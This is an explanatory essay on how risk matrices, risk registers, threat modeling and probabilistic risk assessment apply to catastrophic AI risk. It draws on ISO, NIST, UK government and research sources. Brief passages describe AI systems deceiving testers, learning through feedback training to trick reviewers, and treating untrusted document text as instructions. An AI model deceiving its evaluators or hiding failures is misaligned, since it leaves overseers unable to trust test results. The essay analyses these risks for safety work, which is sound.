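# Risk matrices, risk registers and threat modeling applied to catastrophic AI risk

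## How companies rank risks and model threats

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns each risk a priority based on judgements of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A risk register lists an organisation's risks, with an owner, a rating, existing controls and planned actions for each. In threat modeling, which comes from software security, engineers work out how someone could attack a system, ideally before anyone tries. Companies use these tools for risks such as burglary, ransomware, floods and supplier bankruptcy. In recent years, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have adopted parts of them for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of global systems. Laws and company policies set different thresholds for what counts as "catastrophic".

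### Likelihood and severity

*Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), the general international standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition covers good surprises as well as bad ones, and the objectives are the organisation's own. Safety engineers use a narrower definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey led from the University of Oxford, relies on the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which treats risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The difference matters when the harm falls on someone outside the company.

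ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured or guessed, and whether expressed in words or in numbers. A likelihood is only meaningful over a stated time period. A former ExxonMobil engineer describes refinery practice in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI. Refinery assessors usually use the chance per year, rounded to a power of ten, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. They sort injuries by severity into a few categories, such as first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability and death. For a more precise estimate, companies can multiply a financial loss by its likelihood, which they rarely do with deaths. For example, a $1 million loss with a 1 in 100 chance per year is an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

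A risk matrix plots severity against likelihood. The one below has severity down the side and likelihood across the top, and uses the scales in *Risk matrix*, guidance from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA). Each cell shows its row number multiplied by its column number.

| Severity | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
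| Major (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | **16** | 20 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Minor (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A company whose engineers carry product designs on laptops might rate the loss of one, say in a taxi, as likely (4) with major consequences (4). That risk scores 16, the cell in bold. Theft of an old PC from the reception desk might be just as likely but have negligible consequences, so it scores 4 and nobody meets to discuss it. NZTA classes scores of 20 to 25 as extreme risk, and the activity itself may then have to stop.

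The grid is useful only if its labels are well defined. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines its five likelihood columns as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. These likelihoods cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. For each risk, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic in impact, with a likelihood of 5–25%. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method.

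Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, written for New Zealand's public bodies, advises that the lowest likelihood on the scale must be acceptable even for the highest impact. Otherwise every activity with a severe worst case would be off limits, however unlikely that worst case was. The rule is sensible for a payroll system, but for a harm that could kill millions, whether it is sensible depends on which probabilities the lowest band includes. The lowest band in the British matrix includes both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a billion chance, a fault that critics of matrices call range compression.

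### The ISO 31000 process

The matrix is one tool in a longer procedure, and ISO 31000 sets out the usual version. The standard offers guidelines, so ISO does not let companies use it for certification. The 2018 edition is current, and a third edition has reached the committee-draft stage.

Before assessing particular risks, an organisation sets the context and criteria by deciding what the exercise covers and how much of each kind of risk it will accept. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes risk appetite from risk tolerance. Risk appetite is a broad statement from senior leadership, such as that email should work for the large majority of the day. Risk tolerance is a limit that somebody can check, such as no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. High-hazard industries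 state tolerance as a probability. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, and British nuclear guidance under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Criteria also define the terms used to rate risks. *Risk criteria examples* (2026), from VMIA, the state insurer in Victoria, Australia, supplies sample descriptions for consequences from insignificant to severe, so that managers are more likely to mean the same thing by "major".

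Staff next identify and describe the risks, including those whose sources lie outside the organisation's control. NIST recommends writing each risk as a scenario with a cause, a weakness, an affected asset and a result. In one of its examples, a construction crew cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and takes the financial systems offline.

In the analysis step, companies estimate a risk's likelihood and severity, taking into account existing controls, meaning any measures that maintain or change the risk. ISO warns that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which is a problem when their consequences are severe. It advises combining several techniques in such cases.

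In evaluation, the organisation compares the result with the criteria. It may then do nothing further, keep its existing controls, look for treatments, ask for more analysis or reconsider the objective that created the risk.

To treat a risk, the organisation can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, lower the likelihood, soften the consequences, share the loss through insurance or contracts, or knowingly keep the risk. It can even take on more risk in pursuit of an opportunity. Encrypting engineers' laptops, for example, softens the consequences of losing one but doesn't make a loss less likely. The organisation then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, treats it again. Inherent risk is the level before safeguards, and residual risk is the level after them. The difference between the two is how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or how much their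 owners believe they do.

Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping continue throughout the process. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how large a risk has become, and a good one changes before the risk exceeds the tolerance limit. It might be the number of laptops lost each quarter, or an AI model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Many AI developers also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If every company compares each new model with its previous one, total risk can climb while each increase looks small.

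### One line of a risk register

NIST publishes an example risk register for a fictional organisation, and its fifth entry is a lost laptop. The full entry follows, with the register's columns shown as rows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 5 |
| Priority | 2 |
| Risk description | Someone loses a portable workstation that holds digital designs, for example in a taxi |
| Category | System and communications protection |
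| Likelihood | 0.8 |
| Impact | 0.7 |
| Exposure rating | 56% (moderate) |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $275,000 |
| Response | Encrypt the disks, add remote tracking, back up the designs |
| Owner | Jeffrey Contreras |
| Status | Updated |

The laptop's exposure rating is 0.8 times 0.7, or 0.56, which is an index for ranking risks, not a probability. The laptop ranks below a ransomware attack on the financial systems (0.9 for both likelihood and impact, with a $3.7 million response) and well above the stolen reception PC, a risk the organisation accepts without spending anything. The owner's name may be the most useful field in the table, because it identifies one person who has to answer for the entry.

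A one-line register entry leaves out the reasoning, so NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) recommends a "risk detail record" behind each entry, with the history of the risk, the full analysis and the people accountable for decisions. Each system or department keeps its own register, the organisation merges them, and senior leaders see a ranked profile of the largest risks. By the time a board member reads "moderate", the analysis behind that rating has been summarised several times.

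### Threat modeling

Threat modeling describes how an attack would unfold, which risk registers cover in little detail. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with what they want to protect and then map the system as it actually operates, which often differs from the design documents.

Suppose the company with the laptops keeps its master designs on a file server. The drawing has boxes for an engineer's laptop, a login service, the file server and a backup at an outside cloud provider, with arrows showing the data and commands that move between them. The team marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands pass between parts that it trusts to different degrees. One runs between the laptop and the login service, because anyone on the internet can send a request to the login service. Another runs between the company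 and the cloud provider.

At each boundary the team asks what could go wrong. STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, gives them six prompts:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a thief logs in with an engineer's password.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, for instance altering one dimension in a stored drawing.
- Repudiation is denying an action when no reliable record can prove it, which is easy if five engineers share an account.
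- Information disclosure is the exposure of data to people who should not have it, such as a competitor reading the designs.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable, perhaps by flooding the login page with requests.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers beyond those granted, as when a user with read-only access becomes an administrator.

Each threat on the list has a corresponding defence: a second login factor against spoofing, digital signatures against tampering, individual accounts with logs against repudiation, encryption against information disclosure, request limits against flooding, and the narrowest workable permissions against elevation of privilege.

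Teams can't fix every threat, so they have to rank them, and many do so by multiplying likelihood by severity. Microsoft advises against this for AI systems at very large scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, and multiplying a severe harm by a low probability makes it easy to dismiss. Microsoft recommends setting priorities by severity and using likelihood to choose the type of response, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. Its staff also point out that traditional threat modeling was developed for predictable software, whereas an AI model can treat text from an untrusted document as an instruction.

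### Two meanings of "threat model"

In cybersecurity, threat modeling means identifying threats to a system and the consequences for the people who depend on it. In frontier AI risk management, the term has also come to mean, in some cases, identifying threats that come from the AI system and the consequences for society at large. Ziosi and colleagues call the two uses "very different" in a footnote.

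A security threat model of an AI company might describe how a foreign intelligence service could steal the files that make up a model. The other kind of threat model describes how the model could lead to harm in the world. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, the AI system works as designed and nobody attacks it. Ransomware gangs with moderate resources use it to collect small firms' email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the small firms lose more money.

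Because "threat modeling" can refer to either security or harm, a company can truthfully report that it has done threat modeling after checking its servers, without ever considering what its model might enable. Likewise, a careful account of how a model could help someone build a weapon may not cover theft of that model. The terms "security threat model" and "harm threat model" are clumsier but less ambiguous.

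### Why catastrophic AI risk is a hard case

These tools suit the risk of a lost laptop almost perfectly, for five reasons that don't apply to catastrophic AI risk. Companies have decades of experience with lost laptops, the worst outcome has a price, the company pays most of it, next year's laptops will resemble this year's, and a laptop does nothing to bring about its own loss.

There is no historical record of an AI catastrophe. The ExxonMobil engineer observes that safety engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models of their plants, while AI companies have benchmarks. Public databases of AI incidents help a little, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attracted attention. The databases also can't include kinds of events that haven't happened yet. The lack of a record doesn't by itself make a risk impossible to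 estimate. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by tracing chains of component failures, but they can do this because they know a lot about the components.

The harm also has no clear upper limit. NIST's impact scale stops at 1, and most matrices stop at a fifth level of severity. If a company's top category is its own bankruptcy, it has no higher category for the deaths of a million people. Refineries face a smaller version of this problem. According to the same engineer, assessors who consider scenarios with tens to thousands of deaths switch to an extended matrix and require several redundant layers of protection. He would need an even larger matrix for human extinction, which many AI researchers consider possible.

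Capabilities also change too fast for most review cycles, and a risk register describes only one moment. Developers often assess a model before other companies have built it into products. Ziosi and colleagues add that a test may give the model less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. Many of the controls are as new as the models, so there is no track record of how often they fail.

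Enterprise risk management, as NIST describes it, exists to safeguard an organisation's mission, finances and reputation. ISO tells organisations to take account of anyone their decisions affect, so a company following the standard can count harm to outsiders, but the default focus is still on harm to the organisation itself. Insurance is a good treatment for a company's flood losses, but it does nothing for a bystander who is killed. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer, such as insurance, and risk acceptance from "mitigation" because neither reduces the harm.

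AI is an unusual source of risk because the system itself may act against its operators. NIST's glossary defines a threat source as either a malicious person or an unintended or unavoidable situation, such as a natural disaster or a human error. An AI system that pursues aims its developers never intended fits neither description well. It could also make the evidence about its risks unreliable. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until they need it. The ExxonMobil engineer fears that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. How likely this is remains in dispute, but if it happened, the test scores used in the matrix and the register would also be wrong.

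People who take these difficulties seriously disagree about what to do. Some would keep matrices and registers but design them better, with longer scales, clearer criteria and ratings that count harm to people outside the company. Others would replace the ratings with quantified models. They favour probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chains of events that lead to harm and gives each step a probability. AI companies have mostly taken a third approach. Their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks, rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further safeguards or analysis. Supporters of this approach would pair the thresholds with a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use.

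## The view that matrices and registers should be kept and better designed

People who defend risk matrices argue that every organisation has more risks than it can examine closely, and that a matrix lets a group decide in a single workshop which ones to examine first. They seldom claim that matrices are very accurate. They blame most of the tool's failures on vague labels, badly numbered scales and managers who treat the rating as the decision, all of which can be fixed.

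### What practitioners value

A matrix requires only a list of risks, two scales and some people who know the subject. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), from an emergency-planning body in one English county, puts a list of risks numbered up to 58 on one grid, using the same likelihood bands as the national register. An international terrorist attack with strategic implications is in the highest-likelihood column and the lowest-impact row, presumably because the planners count only harm to Staffordshire. Part of the appeal of a matrix is that a councillor with no training in risk analysis could notice that placement and ask about it.

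In *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK's Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project to screen risks roughly, so that engineers save detailed analysis for the few that need it. Data are often scarce at that stage, and the ministry accepts estimates from experts who know similar systems. Later, a risk's rating can determine how senior a manager must be to accept it.

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, gives a fuller defence. Talbot is a risk practitioner who helped build software that produces matrices, and thinks the workshop discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. In one invented example, staff assess the risk of someone slipping on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. They first call it unlikely, then move it up a category after reading old incident reports and finding more than seven slips in ten years. They also raise the consequence score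 because they realise that an internal committee would look into any injury. The overall rating goes from very low to low, and Talbot points out that fixing the pipe would cost very little anyway. The exercise was useful because it made people read the incident reports. A group assessing an AI catastrophe has no such reports, although Talbot maintains that the discussion would be valuable even without data.

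Registers also require an owner for every risk. At an AI company, the security team clearly owns the risk of model theft, but the risk that a model deceives its testers may not belong to any existing department. An empty owner field would make that obvious.

Talbot's defence has conditions, chiefly that raters define the risk and the scales precisely. Talbot considers "terrorism" and "climate change" too broad to rate and, like NIST, wants each entry to describe a specific scenario, such as financial loss from espionage by competitors seeking sensitive information. "AI misuse" would also be too broad. An entry such as "A criminal gang uses the model to write ransomware and shuts down a hospital network" would be specific enough that two teams working separately would have some chance of rating it alike.

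Talbot was partly answering the risk analyst Tony Cox, who argued in 2008 that matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one and lead to bad spending decisions. Talbot replies that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. That claim is too strong, because anyone with good numerical estimates can rank most pairs. Talbot argues more convincingly that matrices were never meant for choosing what to spend money on. British officials took the same position in a factsheet on the UK's *National Security Risk Assessment*. They explained that a higher priority did not automatically bring more resources, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already had enough funding.

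The defence lacks evidence that organisations make better decisions with matrices than without them. A search for scientific studies showing such an improvement found none, according to a paper summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK's national register is probably the best public example of a carefully designed matrix. The UK Government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026 as the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 95 risks, 8 of which are linked scenarios.

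The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, describes both likelihood and impact as logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity. Each boundary between the matrix's likelihood columns is five times the last, so a risk that scores 3 for likelihood is roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2. If the columns went up in equal steps of 20 percentage points, nearly every national emergency would fall in the first one.

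Government departments own and assess the risks. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate the likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and convert the result into a percentage so that both kinds of risk can be plotted on one grid. They score seven types of harm, including deaths, economic damage and damage to international relations, and combine the scores. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the results. Each score gets a confidence rating, and lines from each dot on the published charts show the uncertainty.

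According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments rate a reasonable worst case for every risk so that the government does not compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

The UK government does change its scores. In the 2026 edition, it raised water infrastructure failure to the top impact level after further analysis, and it added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024. Risk owners must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen the acute risk they own. AI could, for instance, make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. An AI company could copy this arrangement, but it isn't a precedent for rating an AI catastrophe directly, because the government hasn't put AI's long-term impact on the matrix.

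Careful design didn't prevent serious mistakes either. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to COVID Inquiry Module*, a trustee says the inquiry exposed strategic flaws in how the UK had assessed its risks. The Cabinet Office had asked the Academy in 2021 to review the 2019 method, and the Academy made 13 recommendations. The UK Government (2025) reports extensive reforms since then and accepts that it must go further. Defenders can fairly say that the tool was repairable, but the review started a year into the pandemic, and an AI developer might not get a second attempt after a disaster.

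### How people read the grid

Until recently, there was little experimental evidence on whether people understand matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with members of the British public, using imaginary flood risks and the national register's likelihood bands. Participants answered some easy questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required understanding that each step on the scale multiplies the risk.

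People often misjudge how much a one-column move on a risk matrix changes likelihood. Suppose one flood barrier cuts a risk from 10% to 2% and another cuts a different risk from 2% to 0.4%. The first removes 8 percentage points of likelihood and the second removes 1.6, but the improvements look identical on a grid numbered 1 to 5 because each risk moves down one column.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,426 people to a standard matrix with rectangular cells (the kind most organisations use), one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. On the harder questions, people averaged 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix, 7.20 with the square cells, 7.75 with the logarithmic matrix and 7.21 with the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was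 small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels and the key. Half the participants saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The key explaining the categories was either separate or built into the axes (or into the sentences, for those who read text). These were the average scores out of 18:

| Labels | Key | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
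|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference. People who saw 1 to 625 averaged 10.39, against 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5, even though the researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The gap remained large after the researchers excluded questions that participants could answer by reading a multiple off the axis. The shape of the cells mattered little, with no significant difference between the standard and growing versions. Building in the key seemed to help people reading a matrix but hurt those reading text.

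In the text column, people who had the new labels and a separate key but no matrix scored 10.91, about as well as the best matrix group. Better numbers helped a great deal, but it's less clear that the grid did, which weakens the case for keeping it.

There are other reasons for caution. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, whereas a real one may show dozens, and a grid may be more useful when there are more risks to compare. Most participants weren't used to risk matrices, and the researchers warn that experienced users may respond differently. The study measured comprehension, which is only part of making a good decision. Even the best group got nearly 40% of the harder questions wrong.

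The researchers also acknowledge that a label like 625 could make a rough guess look precise. They consider vague words the greater danger, citing intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that the UK used the growing cells in its 2020 register. The 2026 matrix still numbers its categories 1 to 5, with the percentages alongside. So the government adopted the growing cells, which made little difference, but not the change that helped most.

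The same leaflet describes later studies, then under review, on the colours that most matrices use. People preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people showed this preference most. The Ministry of Defence adds that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that put a risk in a cell that gets less management scrutiny. Both biases matter if an AI company can release a model rated amber but has to delay one rated red. Sutherland and Protopopescu would leave out colour when the aim is to inform people.

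### Logarithmic axes

The labels 1, 5 and 25 make it clear that each level is five times the one before. Using such a scale on both axes also gives the matrix a sounder mathematical basis. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes better separate hazards of very different sizes. PrimaTech describes linear axes as a problem in its slides for process-safety engineers.

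Each category in the grid below spans a factor of ten. Each cell shows the sum of its row and column numbers, followed by the expected deaths per year (the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly chance).

| Deaths if it happens | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year (1) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year (2) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 a year (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 (3) | **4:** 0.01 to 1 | 5: 0.1 to 10 | 6: 1 to 100 |
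| 10 to 100 (2) | 3: 0.001 to 0.1 | **4:** 0.01 to 1 | 5: 0.1 to 10 |
| 1 to 10 (1) | 2: 0.0001 to 0.01 | 3: 0.001 to 0.1 | **4:** 0.01 to 1 |

A 1 in 5,000 chance of 500 deaths, a 1 in 500 chance of 50 deaths and a 1 in 50 chance of 5 deaths all come to 0.1 expected deaths a year. They fall in the three bold cells, on a diagonal. This works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

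log(chance × deaths) = log(chance) + log(deaths)

When each category spans a factor of ten, the category numbers are in effect rounded logarithms, so adding them roughly corresponds to multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. The Ministry of Defence cites the International Maritime Organization as an example, whose guidelines add a severity number from 1 to 4 to a frequency number from 1 to 7.

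Many organisations multiply the category numbers instead, as NZTA does. Adding and multiplying can rank risks differently, although Talbot writes that they set the same priorities. On a five-by-five grid, a rare catastrophe (1 and 5) scores 5 by multiplication, and a possible minor harm (3 and 2) scores 6. If every step were a factor of ten, the catastrophe would have about ten times the expected loss, yet multiplication ranks it lower. Addition gives 6 and 5, which is the right order. For anyone worried about rare catastrophes, adding instead of multiplying on properly scaled axes may be the easiest improvement available.

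The grid is still coarse. The middle cell includes both a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 deaths (0.01 expected deaths a year) and a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths (1 expected death a year). The second risk is 100 times as large as the first, but they get the same score. A risk near the top of a cell scoring 4 can also be almost ten times as large as one near the bottom of a cell scoring 5. The Ministry of Defence concludes that a matrix can show large differences in risk but can't establish whether a system meets a numerical safety target.

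Narrower bands reduce the spread of risks within a cell but require more rows. With fivefold bands on both axes, risks in one cell differ by a factor of up to 25. Covering every outcome from one death to the death of everyone alive takes 15 fivefold rows, compared with 10 tenfold ones, and most matrices have between three and eight rows.

The hundredfold limit also applies only to cells with a boundary on every side. In the UK's matrix, the lowest likelihood column has no lower limit and the top impact row has no upper limit. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that "catastrophic" risks in the 2023 register were those associated with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. An event that killed 2,000 people would therefore share a row with one that killed 2 billion. A designer can add rows and columns, as refineries do in their extended matrices,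 but assessors then have to distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance.

Better axes also don't solve the problem of adding risks together. The Ministry of Defence notes that a matrix deals with risks one at a time, so a team can make a danger look smaller by splitting it into several entries. The ministry would use the matrix to flag high-consequence risks for closer study, but advises against relying on it alone for those risks. Defenders who accept that advice are claiming that a matrix is useful for screening, which is much easier to support than the claim that it can be used to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

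### What the EU accepts

European regulators have allowed for the use of matrices in frontier AI. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the code's safety chapter may shape expectations outside Europe.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or in between, and can take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical", a qualitative matrix entry of "probability: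 unlikely" x "impact: high", and a quantitative one of "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage".

The third example could be plotted directly on logarithmic axes, but its unit is euros, so a company would first have to decide how to count deaths. Talbot would want the terms in the second example defined better. The provision on risk estimates sets no numerical meaning for "unlikely" or "high", so two companies could submit the same entry for risks that differ a thousandfold. Whatever the format, companies must use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which might rule out a careless matrix. Whether a risk is acceptable depends mainly on separate tiers of model capability.

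## The view that risk should be estimated with quantified models

Supporters of quantified models want AI companies to write down how a harm would happen, estimate how likely each step is, and compare the result with a limit set in advance. Nuclear power and aviation have worked roughly this way for decades. A rating of "unlikely" is almost impossible to prove wrong, but if a company predicts that its model will double the damage from ransomware and the damage stays flat, the prediction has clearly failed.

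SaferAI, a nonprofit that also grades AI companies on their risk management, has done much of the work on this approach. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into building scenarios that connect a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. It treats a score on a dangerous-capability test as an input to this work. The score measures what a model can do in a laboratory, but not how many criminals would use the model, how well their targets defend themselves or how much damage would follow.

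Without estimating risk, a company also can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to capability thresholds. For example, a company that adds a filter doesn't know whether the filter removed 90% of the risk or 10%.

Experts who agree on a word, as the intelligence analysts did on "serious possibility", may discover that they disagree once they have to give a number. Touzet and colleagues don't claim that numbers are always more accurate than words, since every estimate involves judgement.

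### Five ways to trace a path to harm

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Engineers now have several such techniques, and some work much better than others for software that makes choices.

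A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR. For example, an outsider obtains an AI model's files if a thief steals a password AND the second login factor fails, OR if an insider copies the files. Suppose the yearly probabilities of these causes are 10%, 20% and 1%, and the causes are independent. The thief then has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, and the total probability of the event is just under 3%. Fault trees work well for the servers around a model but badly for the model itself, because a neural network has no equivalent of pumps and valves with known failure rates.

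An event tree starts from an initial event and branches at each point where something could go either way. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can write convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, then on whether existing defences catch the attacks, and, if they don't, on whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. Event trees can include human decisions, so they are useful for analysing misuse after release. They work less well for an AI system that acts on its own, because it may do something the tree doesn't include.

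In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and identify how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. Touzet and colleagues apply it to training a model with human feedback. The failure is that the model learns to deceive, the cause is that the training rewards answers that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. FMEA is a good way to check a list of safeguards, but it is weaker when every part works as intended and the harm comes from the combination.

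System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The controllers can be people, software or whole departments. For example, an automated filter might approve a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol while the human who could override it responds too late. Of the five techniques, STPA probably suits software that makes choices best, because it can find dangers that arise even when no component fails. It produces scenarios, so a company that wants probabilities has to estimate them by another method.

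A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, with a probability for each variable given the ones that influence it. It can represent an attack in which success at one step makes the next step easier, and analysts can update it when a new test result or incident report arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set limits on cyber risk, partly because no single test can show whether a model is too dangerous. The network can include an AI system's choices as variables, but only those that the analysts thought of. It also needs many probabilities, since a variable with five yes-or-no causes needs them for each of the 32 combinations of those causes.

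### An invented example

The arithmetic behind most quantified models of misuse is simple. Suppose terrorists attempt a certain kind of attack 10 times a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success kills 100 people. All the numbers here are invented. The expected number of deaths per year is:

10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20

Now suppose an AI model leads more people to try and makes them better at it, so that there are 15 attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success. The expected number of deaths rises to 60 a year, so the model's marginal risk is 40 deaths a year.

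| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2% | 100 | 20 |
| AI adds attempts only | 15 | 2% | 100 | 30 |
| AI raises success only | 10 | 4% | 100 | 40 |
| AI does both | 15 | 4% | 100 | **60** |
| Both, but the true success rate is 8% | 15 | 8% | 100 | 120 |
| Both, but better medical care halves the deaths | 15 | 4% | 50 | 30 |

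The extra attempts alone would add 10 deaths, and the higher success rate alone would add 20. Together they add 40, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. An assessor who considered each effect separately and added them would miss a quarter of the increase. If the estimated success rate is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated number of deaths is too.

Splitting the success rate into steps shows where a safeguard would help. Suppose an attack requires a workable plan (40% likely), the right equipment (25%) and avoiding arrest (20%). Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success. An AI model that doubles the chance of a workable plan doubles the success rate to 4%. Even a model that always supplied a perfect plan would raise it only to 5%, because the attackers would still need the equipment and could be caught. A new control that halved the chance of getting the equipment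 would halve expected deaths, for example from 60 to 30, without any change to the AI model.

Expected deaths are an average, and most years would have no deaths. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 18% without AI and 46% with it. Some officials would find these probabilities more useful than the averages.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with broad bands

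In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to cover the full range of dangers from an AI system, including ones that nobody has yet studied in detail. They compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Because they have no failure rates to multiply, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

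An assessor begins by listing the system's capabilities and knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. Jackson and colleagues explain that the assessor then considers how each characteristic could cause harm through competence, such as by helping a poisoner with chemistry, and through incompetence, such as by giving a factory worker dangerous advice about chemicals. This is meant to keep assessors from considering only widely discussed dangers.

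The assessor then traces the paths from those characteristics to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. The assessor looks up the likelihood and severity bands in a ten-level risk matrix, records the evidence and assumptions, and combines the results in a report card for the whole system.

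This method also ends in a matrix, but its ratings come from a written chain of events and its bands stand for numerical ranges. The bands are wide because if an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the lowest and highest possible products differ by a factor of 1,000. The method's main strength is probably that it covers many scenarios, though Murray and colleagues, whose own method examines far fewer in much more depth, think the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

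### The SaferAI method

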